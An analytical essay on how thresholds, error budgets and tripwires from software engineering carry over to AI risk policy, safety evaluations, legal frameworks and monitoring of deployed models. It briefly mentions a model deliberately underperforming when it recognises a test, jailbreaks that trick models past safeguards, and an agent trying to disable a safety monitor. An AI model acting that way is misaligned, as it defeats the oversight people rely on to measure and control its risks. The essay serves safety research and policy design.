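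Kelemen, Bényász and Badinka (2014), in *A measurement based software quality framework*, tie the response to the size of the deviation. They worked at ThyssenKrupp Presta in Budapest, which develops electronic steering for cars. Their sample plan for one project sets a maximum number of open defects at each release and three levels of alarm above it:

| Release | Threshold | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
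|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0 | 500 | 550 | 600 | 650 |
| 2.1.0 | 400 | 432 | 464 | 496 |
| 2.2.0 | 300 | 318 | 336 | 354 |
| 3.0.0 | 200 | 208 | 216 | 224 |
| 3.1.0 | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 |
| 4.0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At level 0, the project's quality leader, who is independent of the project team, raises the problem with the project leader. At level 1, it goes to the head of the quality department, and at level 2, the head takes it to higher management. The tolerance for the highest level shrinks from 30% to zero over successive releases, so an excess of 60 defects that would be minor at the first release would be major at the last.

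In the pilot project, the team missed its goals by a wide margin three times. It escalated two of the cases as planned. The third resulted from a lack of resources, and management agreed to postpone the end date and set new thresholds. This may well have been sensible, but it shows that even a steadily tightening schedule depends on managers keeping to the dates.

### Error budgets

Gates check software before release, while error budgets apply to a service that people are already using. AI developers can attach similar triggers to a deployed model. Error budgets come from site reliability engineering, Google's approach to keeping online services running. A team first sets a service-level objective, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the share of requests that are allowed to fail. In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a game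 service gets a million requests in four weeks, so it is allowed 1,000 errors in that time.

While there is budget left, the team releases new versions as usual. Once it has exceeded the budget, it halts all releases except security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority bugs until the service meets its objective again. Stopping releases makes sense because Thurgood estimates that changes cause roughly 70% of outages. Even before the budget runs out, the team must write a postmortem, a review of what went wrong, if a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget. The postmortem must include at least one top-priority action to fix the cause.

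*Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) works through a four-step policy using hypothetical cases. In one, a faulty update raises the error rate from its normal 0.05% to 0.15%, which is one and a half times what the budget allows. After about five days, the errors have used up a week's budget, and the reliability engineers get an alert. Two days later they call in the developers. On day 20 the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause, so releases stop. On day 60 the 90-day budget is gone, and the engineers ask executives for many more developers.

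Whether releases stop can also depend on what caused the errors. In another of their cases, half of all requests fail for an hour, which uses 70% of the 30-day budget, and normal background errors use up the rest. Releases can still continue if the engineers have found the fault, reversed it and judged it unlikely to recur. Thurgood's stricter policy halts releases even then, but it lets developers keep building new features if, for example, a company-wide network failure caused the errors.

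The period over which a team counts errors affects how long its releases are frozen. In *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) compare calendar months with a rolling 30-day window. Under calendar months, a team that exceeds its error budget on the 1st may be frozen for the whole month, while one that exceeds it on the 28th may not have to stop, because its next release falls in the new month. They prefer the rolling window, in which old errors drop out one day at a time. They also advise waiting to lift the freeze until about 20% of the budget is available again, so that a small mishap doesn't immediately restart it.

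Freezes also cause problems. If developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and reach users all at once. Hilton and colleagues report that Google expects an unusually bad week after the freezes it imposes for events such as Black Friday. They treat a freeze as a last resort and suggest milder steps first, such as raising the share of time spent on reliability from 5% to 50%.

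### Who may grant exceptions

Every one of these rules needs someone who can overrule it, and the policies differ mainly in how much they require for an exception. Hilton and colleagues describe a "silver bullet" that lets product managers release a critical feature during a freeze, for instance before a big conference. They can use it only rarely, and each use counts as a failure that requires a written postmortem explaining why they needed it. In Thurgood's policy, disputes over the calculation or the response go to the chief technology officer, who is senior to both sides.

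In SonarQube, only users with a special permission can create or edit a custom gate, and nobody can edit the built-in ones. A project manager without that permission can still assign the project to a different gate, and so could swap a strict one for a lenient one. ONAP, an open-source project for running telecoms networks, has drafted a policy that openly sets stricter gates for some projects than for others. ONAP's *Code Quality Gates* requires 80% coverage of new code in mature "gold" projects and 60% in "silver" ones that are still maturing, but it requires the top rating for security hotspots from both.

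A home-made ratchet like DevX's stores its limit as a number in a file, which the team may keep with the program's code. Anyone who can change the code could then lower the limit too, unless a colleague reviews the change. Lowering it would at least leave a record. Programmers can also pass the check without asking for an exception, by suppressing a warning or writing an empty test.

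## How a tripwire value is chosen for an AI model

AI developers can use expert judgement to set tripwire values, as software teams do to set limits, but it has the same weaknesses in both fields. The data-based methods that software teams use work badly for rare and catastrophic harm.

Nobody has a record of the catastrophes that tripwires are supposed to prevent, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help, so developers can't fit a limit to past cases as they can with software faults. If every class in a program were free of faults, the logistic curve would put the chance of a fault at about zero for every score and give no limit. The lack of disasters so far is also only weak evidence of safety. If something has not happened in T years, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/T per year, at the usual 95% confidence level. Three years without a disaster therefore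 can't rule out a rate of one a year, and showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 years would take 30,000 years without a disaster, with the same models throughout.

A tripwire set at a percentile is easy to calculate but isn't tied to any level of danger. Suppose a developer tests 100 existing models on hacking tasks and sets the tripwire at the 90th percentile. Ten models will set it off even if all 100 are harmless, and the rest will pass even if all are dangerous. Newer models also tend to score higher, so each recalculation would raise the tripwire as the ability became more worrying.

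Relative thresholds, which require only a certain percentage of a program's parts to respect the limit, fail for a different reason. They make sense in software because one awkward method does little harm, whereas one biological attack does a great deal. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of attempts to get weapons advice from it. If people make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

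1 − 0.999^1000

or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the model would have to refuse about 99.999% of attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and this can make matters worse, because a trick that works once will often work for anyone who hears about it.

One idea from software does carry over to AI, which is to set the threshold by starting from an acceptable level of risk, as Morasca and Lavazza do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes something similar, but with a model of how harm could occur instead of a record of software faults.

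### From acceptable risk to a dangerous ability

Their chain begins with a risk threshold, the largest probability and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. Other industries have had such thresholds for decades. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

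Most regulators seem to have copied their limits on acceptable risk from other industries or countries. According to Koessler and colleagues, they could instead base the limits on risks that people already accept, such as driving, or weigh costs against benefits. Copying has produced some agreement on the acceptable risk to an individual, which many regulators set at one in a million a year. But the acceptable rate for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million years to one in 100 billion years, depending on the industry and country.

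Shipping regulators attempted a cost-benefit analysis. They used aviation to work out how much benefit society should get for each expected death, and estimated the benefit from company revenue. Revenue would be a poor guide for AI because it leaves out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

The right number also depends on what it covers. The US regulator of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. It later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same overall. Similarly, an AI company that sets separate limits for biology, hacking and sabotage has to make each one stricter than a limit on the total. The period also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a weapon that takes three years to build.

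For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that AI adds. They would count it in absolute terms, because a 5% increase adds many more deaths for a common cause, such as heart attacks, than for a rare one, such as shark attacks. The baseline is hard to choose, because if a company compares its model with a world that already has its competitors' models, almost any release adds little risk. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

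To get from a risk threshold to a capability threshold, the developer needs a risk model, which sets out the steps between an ability and the harm. Here is a very simple one with invented numbers:

annual risk = a × c × h

where a is the number of serious attempts each year by people who would fail without the model, c is the chance that the model successfully coaches an attacker to a finished weapon, and h is the chance that the weapon kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose the risk threshold is 1 in 10,000 a year, there is one attempt every 20 years (so a is 0.05), and h is 2%. Then the highest acceptable value of c is

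c = 0.0001 / (0.05 × 0.02) = 0.1

and the capability threshold is a 10% chance of successful coaching, the same figure as in Karnofsky's example. But if there are five attempts a year, the answer is 0.1%. Nobody outside government is in a good position to say which is closer. As Koessler and colleagues point out, governments have the intelligence about would-be attackers, while companies know what the models can do.

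The calculation also assumes that the developer has thought of every important route to harm. Koessler and colleagues consider this extremely difficult for a technology with so many uses, and they suggest starting with a few key scenarios. For now, they think risk thresholds should inform the choice of capability thresholds but not determine it. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given the risk estimates if the ability is very beneficial or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. This is realistic, but a company could easily convince itself that one of these exceptions applies.

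Even a rough calculation can help. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. Expressing the risks from biology and hacking in the same units, such as expected deaths, also lets a company see whether it is being much more careful about one than the other.

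Karnofsky takes a less formal approach. He has five criteria for a good tripwire, by which he means the dangerous ability:

- There is a plausible account of how the ability would add to the risks that society already faces.
- Reducing the risk might require difficult safeguards. If cheap ones are enough, a company should adopt them as soon as the risk seems at all plausible.
- Without safeguards, there is a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
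- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a test.
- The ability might emerge fairly soon.

The damage criterion rules out many capabilities. For example, a model might be very good at fraud, but the first cases would probably lead banks to improve their defences before the losses became large enough. In principle, Karnofsky would accept a safeguard only if it prevents more expected damage than it costs, including the cost of delaying useful products. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, a safeguard that halves the chance is worth up to $500 million. The 1% estimate would have to come mostly from judgement. Karnofsky wrote in December 2024 that nobody had yet published an in-depth analysis of the threat behind any of his proposed tripwires.

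### From an ability to a test

The developer then needs a test that it can run. Most tests are far easier than the dangerous task. Karnofsky explains that this was reasonable at first, because a model that can't answer questions about biological weapons is very unlikely to be able to coach an amateur through making one. A low score is therefore reassuring, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous, because textbooks contain many of the answers too.

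This reasoning assumes that the easy task is a prerequisite for the dangerous one, and the developer could be wrong about that. For instance, a model might fail a quiz from memory but do well once it can search the internet.

Easy tests stop being useful as models improve and pass them. Karnofsky therefore wants developers to describe a "limit eval" for each ability, meaning the hardest relevant test that they could in principle run within a year or so. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task of similar difficulty. A limit eval may be too expensive to run often, but developers can use it to judge cheaper tests. A cheaper test is useful if a model that fails it would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. A model that passes the limit eval might still lack the ability in the real world, but there is no better test left. Karnofsky thinks the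 developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability, and act accordingly.

In biology, easy tests already leave much unresolved, a situation Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity". To get better evidence, the company supported an extensive trial involving real laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

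These trials can also be imprecise. Suppose 50 people try a laboratory task with a model's help and 50 try it without. Ten succeed with the model and five without it, so the model appears to double the success rate from 10% to 20%. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the model might not help, or it might more than triple the success rate. A much larger trial would narrow the interval, but it would probably take longer, and the model would be even further out of date when it ended.

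### How far below the limit to act

Suppose the developer has a good test and decides that a model is dangerous if it would succeed at at least 20% of all tasks of a certain kind. The model scores 15% on a sample of these tasks. It seems to be below the limit, but it might have scored 12% or 19% on a different sample.

If s is the score and n is the number of tasks, the upper 95% bound on the true success rate is roughly

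s + 1.645 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

This is a one-sided bound, since the developer is worried only that the true rate is higher than the score. The formula gives these results for a limit of 20%:

| Number of tasks | Score | Upper 95% bound | Rules out 20%? | Highest score that would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 20.9% | No | about 14% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 16.9% | Yes | about 18% |

With 100 tasks, the developer can't rule out that the model has crossed the limit. An exact calculation puts the upper bound on its success rate higher, at about 22%. A model with a true success rate of 20% would score 15% or less in about one in eight 100-task tests. With 1,000 tasks, it would score that low in fewer than one in 10,000 tests.

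The alert margin therefore has to be about 6 percentage points with 100 tasks but only 2 points with 1,000. The longer test also causes fewer false alarms. On the 100-task test, a model with a true success rate of 12%, well below the 20% limit, would score above 14% and set off the alert about one time in five. On the 1,000-task test, the same model would almost never score above the alert level of 18%.

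The extra tasks have to be substantially different, though. If a developer gets to 1,000 tasks by writing ten slight variations of each of 100 tasks, the model will tend to pass or fail all ten versions of a task together, and the test may be hardly more precise than the original 100-task test.

These margins cover only the luck of which tasks were in the sample. The developer also has to allow for weak testing and for progress before the next test. Suppose it guesses that better prompts and tools would raise the score by 3 points. Scores have been rising by about a point a month, and the next test is three months away. On the 1,000-task test, the margin is then

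2 + 3 + 3 = 8 points

and the alert should go off at 12%, so a score of 15% is already too high. Adding the three allowances together is cautious, because everything may not go wrong at once. But the allowance for weak testing is a guess, since testers can't measure what they failed to find. It would be far too small if the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly.

Companies have often described the margin in words rather than numbers. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy let the company deploy a model without the stronger safeguards if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. The principle is sensible, but two people could disagree about whether the same score was far enough away.

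### From an alert to a response

The final link is the response, and the risk model can help here too. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of coaching an attacker successfully. With the same invented numbers as before, the annual risk is

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0005

or 5 in 10,000, which is five times the risk threshold. Safeguards would have to stop four out of five attempts to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. The developer can pay people to attack the safeguards and count how often they succeed. It then has to assume that real attackers, who may have more time and can share what they learn, won't do much better.

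OpenAI ties its responses to two levels of ability. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company tightened its monitoring and security in August 2026, when it had only preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that it had. Acting on weaker evidence gave the company a safety margin without setting a lower score, and it may be the only way to get one when there is no single score to lower.

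### What the law requires

Two major sets of rules now deal with thresholds of this kind, and both leave the actual values to the companies.

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and the law took effect in January 2026. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. These developers must publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess the thresholds they use to tell whether a model has abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

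The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The word "material" is the only guide to how probable the harm must be. A developer can change its thresholds if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

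The European Union's rules are more demanding. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have legal duties under the AI Act, some of which they can meet by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers severe risks. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must normally define a series of risk tiers for each risk it has identified. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, although the company may add other metrics, such as estimates of risk or of the model's tendencies. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Anthropic's early policies would have had trouble meeting this requirement, because the company left its higher safety levels largely undefined.

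The signatory must also justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable and include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for weak testing, improvements in the model after the test, and people getting around the safeguards. Measure 4.1 sets no minimum size or confidence level for the margin. A company with a limit of 20% and a score of 15% could report a margin of 5 percentage points, but a reader would need to know how many tasks were in the test to judge whether that margin is adequate.

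Under Measure 4.2, the company may go ahead with a model only if it has determined the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it has to add safeguards and assess the risks again, and if necessary withhold or recall the model. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, including the safety margin, and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

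Companies still choose how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the main protection as fixing the criteria in advance, because a company then can't adjust them to suit a particular release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on August 2, 2025, with enforcement starting on August 2, 2026, so there has been little time to see how strictly the AI Office will judge a company's justification.

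Anthropic has suggested a firmer rule for the United States. Politico obtained a confidential draft of the company's proposal to Congress in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bar for blocking a model would be more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's definition uses the same figures, but Anthropic's proposal would use them to decide whether a model could be released.

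### How companies define acceptable risk

The law leaves the values to companies, so how well they explain them matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest for defining its risk tolerance (another term for a risk threshold), with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The other nine companies scored below 10%.

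No company combined a severity of harm with a probability that it would accept. Some did define the severity, but they chose very different levels:

| Source | People harmed | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| xAI | more than 100 killed | more than $1 billion |
| OpenAI | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |
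| Karnofsky | no figure | $10 billion or $100 billion, depending on likelihood |

A risk threshold needs a probability as well as a definition like these. A company that wants to prevent an attack that kills 1,000 people might accept a yearly chance of 1% or one in a million, and the two limits would require very different safeguards.

The capability thresholds were mostly vague too. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for giving them numerical values, and phrases such as "meaningful uplift" were typical. One of the few exceptions was OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself, which is reached when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get around them.

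Stelling and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Such clauses have the same problem as percentiles, because a company can meet its standard while the whole industry becomes more dangerous.

The scores measure only what the policies say, so a careful company with a brief policy would score badly, and a precise threshold could score well even if it were much too lenient. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped G42, one of the 12 companies, to write its framework. None of the companies had stated what probability of disaster it considered acceptable. Expecting a number is somewhat harsh when the industry can't yet estimate the risks reliably, but a company could choose one without knowing how to measure the risk.

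Anthropic has since rewritten its policy several times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, is more specific about some abilities. The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there might be hundreds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this threshold and the one for automated AI research as recently updated.

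One way to meet the research threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automated research. The threshold comes with a worked example. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods would each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined improvement would be 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the speed, a year would bring two years' worth of progress, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. The company can count expected as well as observed progress, and its November declaration, which Zinner reported, relied on this.

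In other respects the policy has become less definite. It gives no acceptable probability of harm, and it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, not a legal one. Anthropic also says that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and acknowledges that they may differ greatly on what counts as a good one.

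OpenAI's thresholds may also change. The company announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework to cover safeguards during training as well as after release, and to better reflect what future models will be able to do.

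## How a tripwire works on an AI system in use

A developer that tests a model before release has to guess how people will use it and how hard they will try to get around its safeguards. Once the model is in use, the developer can check those guesses by measuring what share of a random sample of answers contains something harmful, how many users it catches misusing the model, how often paid attackers get past the filters, and how many incidents do real damage. A tripwire on any of these safety indicators can trigger anything from an investigation to the withdrawal of the model.

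A released model can also become more dangerous without retraining, as people find better prompts and connect it to new tools. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise research on AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin developing the system and update it until they retire the system.

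### Thresholds that disprove a claim

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires makers of self-driving cars to use safety performance indicators (SPIs) to detect when a safety case has stopped being true. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a metric with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measured value violates the threshold, the claim is false. The smoothness of a car's cornering is not an SPI, because it may have nothing to do with crashes. The share of pedestrians that one camera misses is not an SPI either, until somebody works out how many misses the car can tolerate given its other sensors.

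Suppose an AI developer claims that its filters stop at least 99% of attempts to get weapons advice, and it pays people to make 1,000 attempts a week. The safety performance indicator (SPI) is the share of attempts that succeed, with a threshold of 1%. If 30 succeed in a week, the claim is false, however well the filters did before release. The developer then has to fix the filters and reconsider every decision that relied on the claim, such as offering the model to the public. A software quality gate, by contrast, only blocks the latest change or release.

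A good result proves less than a bad one. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that a claim can be false even when its SPI is within its threshold. In the example, criminals might know a trick that the paid attackers never tried. The paper therefore proposes "meta-SPIs", which check the other indicators. One meta-SPI goes off if an accident happens when no lower-level SPI had crossed its threshold, because this means the indicators missed something.

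UL 4600 also distinguishes lagging indicators, such as collisions, from leading ones, such as a car's emergency systems switching on unexpectedly. Manufacturers must not rely on lagging indicators alone. The same rule would make even more sense for biological weapons, where the lagging indicator is an attack. The response depends on how much the risk has risen. A car maker might reduce its cars' speed, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, take the whole fleet off the road. An AI developer could disable a tool, limit biology questions to vetted users or take the model offline.

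Some researchers want to use SPIs in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case whose main claim is that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody could check this by counting such events, so an SPI would have to track a lower-level claim, such as one about the sketch's AI assistant, which flags suspicious use to staff. The sketch also has a condition that works much like an SPI. It allows for a year of improvements to prompts and tools and a set amount of extra training, and the developer has to write a new case if the model goes beyond these allowances.

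### Pairing risk with control

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets thresholds in pairs, because a model's safety depends on both its abilities and its safeguards. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test, stands for the level of danger, and a key control indicator for how well the safeguards work. Each pair is an if-then commitment that requires the control indicator to meet its threshold once the risk indicator reaches its own. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, needs a certain level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year.

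Once a developer has fixed the acceptable risk and the risk indicator's threshold, the control threshold follows. In the earlier bioweapons example, safeguards had to stop four out of five attempts to keep the annual risk at 1 in 10,000. Suppose that a new trick spreads after release and the safeguards now stop only three out of five. The annual risk becomes

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.0002

which is twice the limit, although the model is no more capable than before. Or suppose the safeguards hold, but a new tool raises the model's chance of coaching an attacker successfully from 50% to 80%. The safeguards then have to stop seven out of eight attempts.

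Developers therefore need to watch both indicators after release. Campos's team suggests counting the interactions each month in which a user jailbreaks the model, meaning they trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The team also suggests tracking developments outside the company, such as criminals' use of AI, and checking the usage logs for real incidents. Too many incidents would suggest that the original risk estimate was too low.

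A monthly count of jailbreaks can change even when the safeguards don't. It will double if the number of users doubles, and it will fall if the company gets worse at detecting jailbreaks. The total is a better guide to harm, but the rate relative to usage better reflects the quality of the safeguards. A developer should probably track both, and regularly test its detector on known jailbreaks.

### What a clean record proves

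The earlier rule for years without a disaster also works for answers without harm. If reviewers read n randomly chosen answers and the true rate of harmful ones is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about

3 / n

If reviewers read 3,000 answers and find none harmful, the rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At 10 million answers a day, that would be 10,000 harmful ones. To bring that upper limit down to 1 in a million, the reviewers would have to read 3 million answers without finding a harmful one, or 6 million if they recognise only half of the harmful answers they see.

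Random sampling is therefore a slow way to study rare harms. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient method for estimating how likely a model is to produce harmful output, which could guide decisions about deployment. But even a precise rate for ordinary users is a poor guide to the risk from determined attackers, since harmful answers may be rare only because few people ask for them.

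People can also easily read too much into a single event. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet with exactly this rate has a 63% chance of at least one incident in 100 million kilometres and a 26% chance of at least two, but only a 2% chance of at least four. One incident is therefore almost no evidence against the claimed rate, while four are strong evidence. This reasoning suits incidents that society can tolerate occasionally, but a developer that finds its model has helped with a biological attack should act on that first incident.

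### False alarms add up

If a daily check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will cause

365 × 0.01 = 3.65

false alarms a year. Twenty such checks will cause 73, or one every five days. Staff who have to investigate them all may well stop taking them seriously, just as programmers ignore a quality gate that fails too often.

The developer could cut false alarms to 3.65 a year across all 20 checks by lowering each check's false-alarm rate to 0.05%, but each check would then miss more real problems. Suppose the indicator follows a bell curve and a real problem raises it by three standard deviations. A check with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 75% chance of catching the problem on any given day. At 0.05%, the chance falls to 39%, and the check needs three days to do as well. That delay matters much more if the model is giving out weapons advice than if it is flattering its users too much.

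False alarms are an even bigger problem when a monitor checks every conversation. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes monitors that check an answer while the model is still writing it. For example, a second model scores how likely the answer is to be safe, and the monitor compares the score with a threshold. The paper shows how to set the threshold to keep the monitor's error rate below a chosen level, either on average or with high probability. But the score is imperfect, and adjusting the threshold can't make up for information the score lacks.

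Suppose a monitor checks 10 million conversations a day, and 10 of them are serious attacks. It catches nine of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations. This produces about 10,000 flags, of which only about one in 1,100 is a real attack. That may be good enough for sending a conversation to a slower, more careful check, but it would be a terrible basis for banning users.

### Sudden jumps and slow drift

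A developer also has to decide whether to judge each day separately or to add up evidence over time. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 random answers a day and find an average of 100 that break a rule, with a standard deviation of 10. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, raises an alarm when one day's count is more than three standard deviations above the average, in this case above 130. The average could rise to 110 and stay there for weeks without setting off the alarm.

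A cumulative sum catches such changes sooner, because it adds up small excesses. After each day's count x, the developer calculates

S = the larger of 0 and (yesterday's S + x − 105)

and raises an alarm if S is above 50. The 105 is the usual average plus half of the increase that the developer wants to catch. A steady count of 110 adds 5 a day, so S passes 50 on the 11th day. If the counts follow a bell curve, the average time before an alarm is roughly:

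| Average daily count | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no change) | 740 days | 930 days |
| 110 | 44 days | 10 days |
| 140 | just over 1 day | 2 days |

The first row shows how often each method gives a false alarm. The cumulative sum detects the small increase much sooner than the control chart does, and the large one slightly later. If the count rises by one a day, ignoring random variation, the cumulative sum would go off on day 15 and the control chart on day 31. A developer can run both.

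Both methods need a fixed baseline. If the developer recalculates the usual average every week, each new average will include any slow drift. Test coverage can gradually fall in a similar way when a team compares each build only with the last one. Neither method identifies the cause of a change. A news story about poisons might prompt many unusual questions and raise the count without any change in the model.

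### Low estimates and late warnings

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, distinguish two ways testing can fail. The estimate of a model's danger can be too low (bias), or the developer can learn too late that the model has crossed a threshold (lag). They simulate models whose danger rises by one level per step on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. The estimate is the highest level any test has detected, so it can never exceed the true level.

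In the first simulation, the tests are equally sensitive at every level, and the estimate settles at a roughly constant distance below the true value. Making the tests four times as sensitive cuts the average lag from 1.5 steps to 0.5. Even the less sensitive tests completely miss fewer than 10% of crossings.

The results get much worse if testing thins out above level 6, for example because nobody has had the resources to build harder tests. The weaker tests now miss 40% of crossings. The chance of a miss depends on the detection rate at each level beyond the threshold. The reported result fits a rate of 0.5 from level 5 to 6 and 0.1 from level 6 to 10:

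e^−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) = e^−0.9 ≈ 0.41

If the threshold is in the thinly tested range, the tests miss more than 80% of crossings. Putting nearly all the testing effort into the highest levels of danger doesn't solve this, because the developer then has little idea how fast the danger is rising until after the model has crossed the threshold. Bova's team recommends dividing the effort between the current level of danger and higher ones.

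The numbers are only illustrative, because the simulations assume that tests never give false alarms and the researchers found it hard to estimate how sensitive real tests are. But the distinction between bias and lag is useful for a model in use, because they need different remedies. A company that reviews only English conversations will get a biased estimate, however often it repeats the review. If it instead reviews a perfect sample every three months, its figures will be accurate but up to three months late. An alert margin can make up for either problem only if the company knows roughly how large the problem is.

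Early detection also achieves nothing if people explain the warnings away. The study lists motivated reasoning among the barriers to good testing, because staff under a tight deadline may dismiss the first warnings as false alarms and put their effort into justifying the dismissal.

### Differences from running a website

Teams that run websites have far more events to learn from than developers watching for serious AI incidents. Thurgood's game service, for example, had an error budget of 1,000 failed requests in four weeks, so its team would soon notice if errors doubled. Suppose one kind of serious AI incident happens once a year on average, and the rate then doubles. A developer that accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm would need about nine years of data to have an 80% chance of noticing. The developer therefore has to watch more common warning signs instead, such as failed safeguards,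 and hope that they rise and fall with the serious incidents.

Mistakes are also easier to reverse on a website. If an update causes errors, the team can often restore the previous version within minutes. An AI developer can go back to an older model too, but it can't take back weapons advice the model has already given or undo everything an AI agent has done. If the developer has let people download the model's weights, it can't withdraw the model at all. A freeze on new releases, the usual penalty for exceeding an error budget, would not stop people from misusing the current model.

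*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a paper on AI agents, recommends using a rate threshold (2% in its illustration) to escalate a problem and retest the system, but not as the only trigger for blocking it. This advice seems right, because a rate describes many past actions and can't show whether the next one is dangerous. A single attempt to disable a safety monitor may justify stopping the agent at once, even if its overall rate is low.

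Someone also needs the authority to stop the service. Stelling and colleagues reviewed 12 company policies in 2025 and found that it was often unclear who had the final decision. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. Anthropic mentioned withdrawing a released model as a last resort. OpenAI promised to halt development at critical levels of ability but did not address withdrawal, and xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". An engineer who gets an alert couldn't tell from such wording whether to act.

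### Published triggers and duties to report

No AI developer appears to have published a numerical threshold at which it would automatically restrict or withdraw a model in live use. In the same 2025 review, nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on monitoring released models for new kinds of risk. Anthropic's policy at the time had the rule most like an SPI. For models that needed its third level of safeguards, the company had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and then review the system regularly.

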